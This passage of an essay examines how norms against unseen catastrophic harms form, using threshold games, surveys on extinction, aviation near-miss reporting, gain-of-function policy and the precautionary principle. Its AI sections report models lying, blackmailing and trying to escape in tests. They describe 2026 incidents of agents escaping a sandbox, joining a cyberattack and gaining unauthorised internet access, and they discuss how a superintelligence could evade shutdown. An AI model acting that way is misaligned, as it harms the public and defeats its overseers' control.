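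When players knew both the threshold and the loss, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it. Barrett and Dannenberg then let the threshold lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after everyone had bought their chips. These groups pledged about 158 chips each, slightly more than the groups with a known threshold, but bought only 77. Results were much the same in a fourth version, where both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

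The players' incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. If the tenth player buys 14, she saves €1 but loses €15, so she does better by buying all 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, and the chip also pays her €0.05, so she gets €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would gain from buying it even though no individual would.

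In general, let X be the loss, c the price of a dear chip, b what each chip pays every player, and R the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. If the others are doing their share, a player gains by doing hers as long as

X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b)

With these stakes the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each:

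| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

Behaviour changed where the formula said it would, between a range of 10 and a range of 20. (The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication.)

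Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found a weaker effect over ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 players, in groups of six, started with $40 each and lost 90 per cent of what remained if they missed the target. Groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss when the target was known to be $120, but a 42 per cent chance when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Selfishness can't explain all of that drop, because players would have had to contribute all their money to be completely safe. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group acting purely in its common interest would have contributed about $107, and the groups contributed $101.

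Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned more about the target. Learning that it lay between $84 and $156 made no clear difference. Groups told that it lay between $108 and $132 contributed more, and their chance of avoiding the loss rose to 61 per cent, though with only ten groups this second increase was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups paid the full $132 that guaranteed they would avoid the loss, although it would have cost each player only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

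The encouraging result for a new technology is that people needed to know which step would cause the loss, but not how bad it would be. Opponents of mirror life have something like this in mind when they propose stopping research just short of a complete mirror genome. It is much harder to say how capable a machine or how contagious a modified virus has to be before it is dangerous.

People can also draw a line where there is no natural threshold. The risk of a crash rises gradually with alcohol, but British law sets a limit of 80 milligrams. Barrett argues that when a natural threshold is known, fear of the catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement. Without one, people have to impose a penalty themselves, because a driver at 85 milligrams knows that nothing special happens at 80. For countries, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol, which restricted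 trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Human extinction is the worst harm nobody has seen. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. The interesting question, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is whether going from the first outcome to the second is worse than going from the second to the third. Someone who thinks mainly about the people who die should say it is, since the first change involves four times as many deaths, while someone who thinks mainly about the future humanity would lose should say the second change is worse.

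Most people chose the first. Schubert and colleagues also tried several variations. The table gives the share of people who thought the second step was worse, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Zebras die, not people | 44 per cent | 35 per cent |
| People become sterile but do not die | 47 per cent | 29 per cent |
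| With a reminder to consider the long term | 50 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a long and wonderful future | 77 per cent | 67 per cent |

The American survey was a replication, and it reproduced every difference from the plain version except the one for sterility. Among Oxford students, the figure for the plain version was 37 per cent. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted.

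A rule against building a dangerous virus doesn't depend on people thinking that extinction is far worse than the death of 80 per cent of humanity, since either would be reason enough for the rule. People also don't seem indifferent to extinction. In a separate survey in the same work, 78 per cent of American respondents called it bad, and on average respondents felt strongly that someone should prevent it.

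*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in the United States and China but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66 and 70 per cent of people said human extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American put the chance of it at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent at 15 per cent. But they thought the chance would have to reach 30 and 40 per cent respectively before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. One experiment got people to lower that threshold and another taught them to multiply probabilities by stakes, but neither changed how they ranked extinction against other problems.

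When Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing car crashes came last. But a low ranking doesn't mean a norm is weak, since plenty of people who would rank road safety last would still be disgusted with a friend who drove home drunk. People's doubts about their own influence are more worrying for an early norm. They rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and ordinary citizens' ability at 3.0.

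### What a norm needs

Bicchieri's definition of a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, not on harm. People can form those expectations by talking to each other, as biologists did when they paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. So in principle a norm can form before the harm. While a technology is new, it may also help to publicize that hardly anyone has misused it, which is usually true at that stage. The Montana campaign worked in a similar way, by telling young adults that most of their peers already behaved well.

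In the threshold games, strangers exchanged pledges once, and nearly all of them kept their word if they knew the threshold. This doesn't demonstrate a norm, because keeping a pledge was also in each player's own interest, provided the others kept theirs. A social norm matters when people's interests conflict, as they did when the threshold was uncertain. Most players then broke their pledges, so pledges alone didn't produce a norm where the players needed one. But the players were anonymous and had no way to shame anyone afterwards. A norm had little chance to form under those conditions, so the games don't show that one can't.

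An early norm would still be fragile, partly because the harm has no victims yet. Schubert and colleagues' results suggest that sympathy for the particular people who die drives much of what the public feels about catastrophes. Mothers Against Drunk Driving could hardly have existed without the mothers of victims. Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to show, so they had to use photographs of men blinded by gas.

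Before a harm has been observed, there may also be nobody to condemn for causing it. People learn what others think of a rule largely by watching what happens to someone who breaks it. When Chinese scientists denounced He Jiankui, they made their view clear to other biologists. If nobody can break a rule yet, a scientist may sincerely support it but wonder whether others' support is sincere, and a rival with an ambitious project may wonder the same thing.

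It is also hard to see whether a norm has succeeded, because a rare harm may not occur for decades with or without one. People who grow up in those decades will never have seen the harm, and the button-clicking experiments suggest that they will underweight the danger. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements that had been through major floods. People first moved to safer ground, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river. By contrast, people are reminded of the danger of drink-driving every year, when the government publishes the number of deaths.

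On Bicchieri's account, people can follow an existing norm without remembering why it began, which gives some hope that they could feel bound by a norm against a harm nobody has seen. A party guest who takes a taxi after drinking to avoid her friends' disapproval needn't know any crash statistics. An early norm should therefore be more stable once it has taken hold than while it is forming. Being established won't help the norm much with people who obey only because they find it reasonable, since they will want to hear the reason again.

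### From students to states and companies

The players in the threshold games were mostly students risking small sums for about an hour. They all had the same resources and faced the same loss, and they knew the exact range in which the threshold lay. States and companies differ in all these respects. Some would gain far more than others from a dangerous technology, and some don't believe in the danger. These differences probably make cooperation harder than it was in the laboratory.

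Other differences between the games and real life suggest the opposite. Governments deal with each other for decades, and they can inspect, bargain, and punish a country that breaks its word. Hurlstone and colleagues' players, who could watch one another over ten rounds, coped better with an uncertain threshold than Barrett and Dannenberg's, who chose only once. But the games differed in too many other ways to be sure that repetition was the reason. Companies also have lawyers, insurers and employees who may refuse to do something they think is wrong, and none of the games included such people.

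The games also fit some dangers better than others. They were designed with climate change in mind, where the damage depends on total emissions and one player can make up for another's neglect. Preventing an engineered plague is different, because a single laboratory might be enough to cause it and extra restraint elsewhere wouldn't help. The closest parallel in the experiments is the two groups that failed even though they knew both the threshold and the loss. In each, one of the ten players bought far fewer chips than pledged, and all ten lost their €15.

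## Can near misses and small accidents teach enough?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses should help norms form before a disaster, because they reveal a danger without killing anyone. Airlines have learned from them for fifty years. But people can also take a near miss as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the space shuttle's managers did when hot gas eroded the seals on flights that landed safely.

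### How airlines learn from crashes that didn't happen

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington in bad weather hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

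The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the scheme the next year. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened. An analyst reads the report, sometimes phones the sender for more detail, and removes anything that would identify the sender. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts the anonymous reports in a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

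Serious events also get a formal investigation. Under the international rules, its only purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. Lawyers can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less reason to fear them. The board can't make rules itself. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must reply but doesn't have to agree.

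The system depends on several things that many other fields lack:

- A traceable cause. Flight recorders, radar tracks and wreckage usually let investigators work out which part failed or which instruction someone misread.
- People who notice the near miss and can report it without ruining their careers.
- Many similar flights, so that a lesson from one aircraft applies to thousands of others.
- Someone who reads the reports and has the power to change the practice.

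The traceable cause matters most, because without one the reports are only alarming stories. But even in aviation, knowing about a danger isn't always enough to get it fixed. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Nobody had acted on the warnings in existing records. When the NTSB reviewed those records after the collision, it found 15,214 occasions in little more than three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there, including 85 when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

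Action has also been slow since the crash. In July 2026 the House and the Senate still had competing safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In August an airliner came too close to the president's helicopter (Skores, 2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*). By September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*).

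### Why a lucky escape can look like safety

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. They gave business students, NASA staff and space contractors a story about Chris, who manages the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. Because time is short, Chris skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In one, the spacecraft works. In another, the flaw causes a problem, but the craft still sends back its data because the sun happens to be at a helpful angle. In the third, the same problem occurs with the sun at a bad angle, and the craft is lost.

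Chris makes the same decisions every time, and the near miss differs from the loss only by luck. Yet participants rated Chris's decisions and leadership about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free flight.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to choose whether to drive on through an approaching dust storm or stop to protect the wheels. All of them knew the odds that a storm would wreck the wheels, but some also learned that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. Those participants were more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that knowing about the earlier storms made the same odds feel less dangerous.

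A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that the two kinds behave like this each time someone uses it:

| | Disaster | Near miss | Smooth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Sound system | 0 per cent | 2 per cent | 98 per cent |

After a near miss, the chance that the system is flawed is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent. But if the person in charge records only that there was no disaster, the chance is 0.90 / (0.90 + 1.00), or 47 per cent, slightly lower than before. The same event should have caused alarm and instead gives a little reassurance. (The numbers are invented, but the direction will be the same whenever flawed systems produce many more near misses than sound ones.)

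How people interpret a near miss affects whether they become more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) asked people about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

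These are mostly decisions in invented stories, but *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, used American airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. Even though the industry has the best reporting system, they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

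### Will AI give a warning that people can use?

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited accident that could prompt action against a much larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most capable AI, doubt that one would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they note that some warnings have already come. In laboratory tests, AI models have lied, cheated, resorted to blackmail and tried to escape. The two describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". Each episode was rare or happened in a contrived test, so people could explain it away. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to treat a slightly more competent attempt next year as old news.

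They also argue that any clear disaster will come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost everything, wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to stop it. The public may therefore learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they should be allowed to rush to build a better AI for defence.

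Yudkowsky and Soares's last argument is that AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to find the causes of failures. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft traced it to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the capsule. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the cause. A company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. If they are right, AI developers lack what aviation's system most depends on, which is the ability to work out why an accident happened.

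Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning shot might work if people in government had already prepared a response, which is close to what Birkland found about focusing events. Their example is the invasion of Iraq. The United States invaded after the attacks of September 2001 because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to be much more ordinary. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of an AI method from the products built on it and the slow process by which people adopt them. They think most of the risk comes from use, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not cause a sudden increase in harm. Factories took nearly forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign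 their buildings and retrain their workers. Although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think new dangerous uses will emerge one at a time and that governments can regulate them as they appear. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall.

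The Flash Crash met all the conditions for learning from harm. It was brief and survivable, exchanges had a record of every trade, and regulators could change the rules within weeks. It is a good example of a warning that worked, but we can't infer from it how often AI will produce such warnings.

A related argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could destroy them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from popular articles and books and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to the argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give it access to terrible weapons. They could intervene at any of these points, or switch it off afterwards.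 In the shortest version, the psychologist Steven Pinker says "don't build one" to people worried about a doomsday computer.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence might get resources through trade or fraud, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone could shut it down. They see more promise in the decision whether to build one, but that checkpoint works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system in advance and all agree to stop. They doubt both, because models have gained abilities that their makers didn't predict, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

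Yudkowsky and Soares's case against the later checkpoints follows almost directly from the definition, since a system that outwits people at everything will also outwit their attempts to shut it down. The case is weaker for earlier systems. A model might be able to escape a test and do damage without being able to resist a shutdown, and an accident with such a model could be the clear warning that Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect.

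Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore expect incidents to accumulate without any firm limit on the most capable systems, until a final failure that nobody can correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect harm to grow gradually with use, and rules to be written in response, one application at a time. They describe their forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a single surprise can't refute it.

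### Did COVID-19 change the rules on dangerous research?

Many people assume that a large enough shock would force governments to act, even if small ones don't. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is a good test of this. Scientists call some of this work "gain-of-function" research, and do it partly to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Critics had warned for years that an altered virus might leak from a laboratory. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and researchers still dispute whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident.

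The American rules changed like this:

| Date | What happened | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Two teams make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets | Flu researchers pause the work for about a year, and the government starts to review risky experiments on 15 agents |
| 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories, with no known illness among staff | A pause on new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous |
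| 2017 | No particular accident | Case-by-case review replaces the pause |
| 2020–2023 | COVID-19 | Expert advisers recommend wider oversight, but no new policy follows |
| May 2024 | | A broader policy, due to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | | An executive order suspends funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and calls for a replacement policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | | The replacement policy, with penalties for grant holders |

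The near misses of 2014 brought a faster response than the pandemic did. That June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. The funding pause followed in October. The government announced a broader policy more than four years after COVID-19 appeared, and its replacement took another two years.

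Several differences may explain this. In 2014, investigators could say exactly what had gone wrong, and the ferret experiments had already started a debate about what to restrict. Nobody could establish how the COVID-19 pandemic started, and views about it soon divided along party lines. Scientists who accepted that the virus might have leaked from a lab risked appearing to take a political side. Governments were also busy with the emergency.

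Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that such research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and argued from this that even a huge shock may achieve little. The American policy of July 2026 weakens that argument somewhat. COVID-19 probably made a strict policy more likely, although nobody can show that it would not have come anyway. But the policy, which also covers mirror life, works mainly through federal funding, and Yudkowsky and Soares found little or no coordination between countries. After a disaster on this scale, one government took six years to tighten the conditions on its own grants, which is slow even compared with the response to drink-driving.

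### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies have since had accidents too. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds joined a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, moved to shut the agents down and paused training for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia or leaked users' private images.

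These were small-scale harms, but the next event was closer to a near miss. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced better safeguards, a research model under test gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it closed the gap, and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

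OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new safeguards. The most advanced training now runs with no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

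In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, OpenAI treated the September event as a disaster that almost happened. The July attack had probably made the danger hard to ignore. The response also went further than Yudkowsky and Soares might have predicted, since a leading company gave up eleven days of work on its most valuable models. But the company did find one kind of traceable cause. It described a fault in its network controls, which engineers can inspect and repair. It is much harder to trace why a model uses such a gap when it finds one, and strengthening the controls doesn't explain that.

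A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says it wants to produce safety cases before training runs, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new behaviour.

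The incidents also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expected harm to come mainly from products in use, and to grow no faster than people adopted them. These agents did damage during testing, before any customer could use them. The AI Security Institute (2026), a British government body, also observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October, that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the harm was limited and that OpenAI adapted to it, though its first attempt to adapt lasted only about a month.

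### Did one company's reaction become a rule?

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) links this agreement to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had issued a dire warning, so the accidents may not have been the main cause. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, so one company's practice can evidently spread to another without a law.

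On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei presented the decision as proactive and not prompted by any incident at Anthropic. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. This is the closest that other companies have come to learning from OpenAI's accidents the way airlines learn from one another's crashes. But Anthropic chose the measure and the length of the wait itself, and can drop either.

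No government had made the pause a general requirement by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute wants developers to agree on good practice and does not seek to impose it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cites "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now concrete. It describes a race without rules among companies and countries, and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Amodei wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

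The companies' statements fit Bicchieri's description of people who would follow a rule if they could count on others to follow it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They propose shared thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. They haven't yet specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg's players mostly kept their pledges when they knew where the danger began, and mostly broke them when they didn't.

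## When is it reasonable to prohibit before the evidence is in?

By late 2026, the heads of several AI companies had agreed that they should slow down because of a danger none of them could measure. Lawyers usually discuss this kind of restraint as the precautionary principle, while economists ask how much waiting is worth. The economists' question is more useful because answering it shows which facts would make a ban a mistake.

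### The precautionary principle

In the 1970s, West Germany based its environmental policy on a principle of foresight, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Versions of the idea have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents. They differ so much that two supporters of "the precautionary principle" may agree on very little. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2002) arranges them from weak to strong.

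The Rio Declaration of 1992 sets a weak rule for acting before the evidence is in. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, though they may still postpone them for other reasons. The declaration from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread goes further. It covers any threat to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An even stronger rule came from a European conference on the seas, which declared in 1994 that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity.

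Sunstein also borrows a classification from another lawyer, Richard Stewart, who sorted the versions by what they require. The examples in the last column are not Stewart's, and some fit only roughly.

| Version | What it requires when the danger is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty alone must not prevent regulation | The American proposal on leaded petrol in 1972 |
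| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A drink-driving limit of 20 milligrams |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Secure laboratories for recombinant DNA |
| Prohibition | Stop, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The appeal against creating mirror life |

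Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans said that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. He objects to the strong version, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

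### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction at all, which he considers a worse problem than the usual complaint that it is too cautious. A country that fears reactor accidents can refuse to build nuclear power stations, but it will then probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Both choices carry a possible risk of serious harm, so the strong principle forbids both. The same problem arises with medicines. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from other patients, so someone could call either long or short testing precautionary.

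People still find the precautionary principle helpful, and Sunstein attributes this to how they perceive risk. They notice one danger and overlook the ones that would replace it. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the possible harm from a new technology matters more to them than the benefits they would miss. They also tend to assume that nature is safe and that danger comes from human interference. Which risks people treat cautiously then varies from place to place. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

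This objection is strong when the dangers on the two sides are of similar size, as they may be with coal and nuclear power, but weaker when they are not. Never building mirror bacteria may make some drugs more expensive to produce, but nobody has suggested that it would wipe out species. The strong principle does favor prohibition in this case, but only because someone has compared the dangers on both sides and found them very unequal, which is what Sunstein wants regulators to do anyway.

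In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later proposed a narrower rule for extreme cases, arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when that case is a catastrophe. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even at a low probability. Second, politicians delay without good reason when the burdens of a precaution fall now and the benefits come in the distant future. Third, people sometimes can't estimate the probabilities, a situation called uncertainty as distinct from risk. Under uncertainty nobody can work out an average outcome, so it is more reasonable to compare the worst outcomes and avoid the most terrible.

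The narrower rule avoids the paralysis only if just one of the options could lead to catastrophe. An AI company may think that stopping could be catastrophic as well as continuing, because a careless rival might reach a dangerous capability first. Comparing worst cases won't help such a company much, so it has to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They base this duty on the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They accept that the principle's exact legal content is disputed, and the United States has long been ambivalent about it. Even if they are right, a duty to reduce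 the risk doesn't determine whether a government should ban, test, tax or slow the technology.

### What is waiting worth?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the choice between preserving a piece of wild land and developing it. Owners who preserve the land this year can still develop it next year, but once they develop it they can't bring the wilderness back. Preserving it therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, because the owners may learn something in the meantime and can act on it only if they still have both options. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for owners who aren't averse to risk.

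Suppose a new technology is worth 20 if it is safe and costs 200 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 5 per cent, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Using it now is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9

on average, so a government that had to decide today, once and for all, should allow it. But suppose a test will settle the question. If the technology proves safe, the delay will have cost 2, and if it proves dangerous nobody uses it. Waiting is then worth

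0.95 × (20 − 2) = 17.1

which is nearly twice as much.

| Choice | Value if the possible loss is 200 | Value if the possible loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 9 | −31 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then use it | 7.1 | −32.9 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters as much as the second because, without new information, the government faces the same gamble later and has also borne the losses from delay. A pause without any investigation is therefore hard to defend on these grounds, unless people use the time to build protections. When the possible loss is 1,000 and no test will become available, the best choice is never to use the technology, even though it is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

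In general, let B be the benefit if the technology is safe, L the loss if it is dangerous, p the chance of danger and c the cost of delay. Waiting for a conclusive test is better than using the technology now if

pL > (1 − p)c

The benefit B drops out of the comparison, because a safe technology eventually arrives whether or not the government waits. If a dangerous technology would cause a loss of 200 and delay a loss of 2, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of danger, p, is above about 1 per cent. If the danger would cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. This helps somewhat with harms that nobody has seen, where any estimate of p is unreliable, because a government only needs to know whether p is above a fairly low threshold, not whether it is 5 or 15 per cent.

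Waiting for a test that never raises a false alarm is still better than immediate use if the test catches at least 19 per cent of dangerous technologies. With a loss of 1,000, however, passing the test doesn't justify using a technology if the test catches fewer than about 66 per cent of dangerous ones.

Everything so far depends on the step being irreversible. If people could spot a dangerous technology early and withdraw it after losing only 10, using it now would be worth 18.5, which beats waiting. Arrow and Fisher's argument would then favour going ahead. (Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt that withdrawal will stay so cheap.)

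The formula can also be abused. If L is enormous, almost any p above zero will justify almost any delay, which is in effect the strong precautionary principle. One safeguard is to ask for some account of how the harm would come about before putting a number on it. The scientists who warned about mirror life gave such an account. Sunstein notes that even the strong principle needs some threshold of scientific plausibility to avoid absurdity.

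### Where does the knowledge come from?

In the example, a test becomes available on its own, but in reality somebody has to find out whether the technology is dangerous. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time is the teacher. In their model every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster in store, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it comes, some industries can switch back and others are stuck. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If μ₀ is the chance they give it at the start and λ is the rate at which a disaster would show itself, then after t quiet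 years the chance is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being capable of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. By the formula, that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. An industry should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back, so the industries where misuse would do least damage should switch first. In the example, the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries can't switch back. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

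That assumes the new technology grows 2.6 per cent a year and the old one 2 per cent. If the new technology grows 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. When the benefits keep growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little. The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

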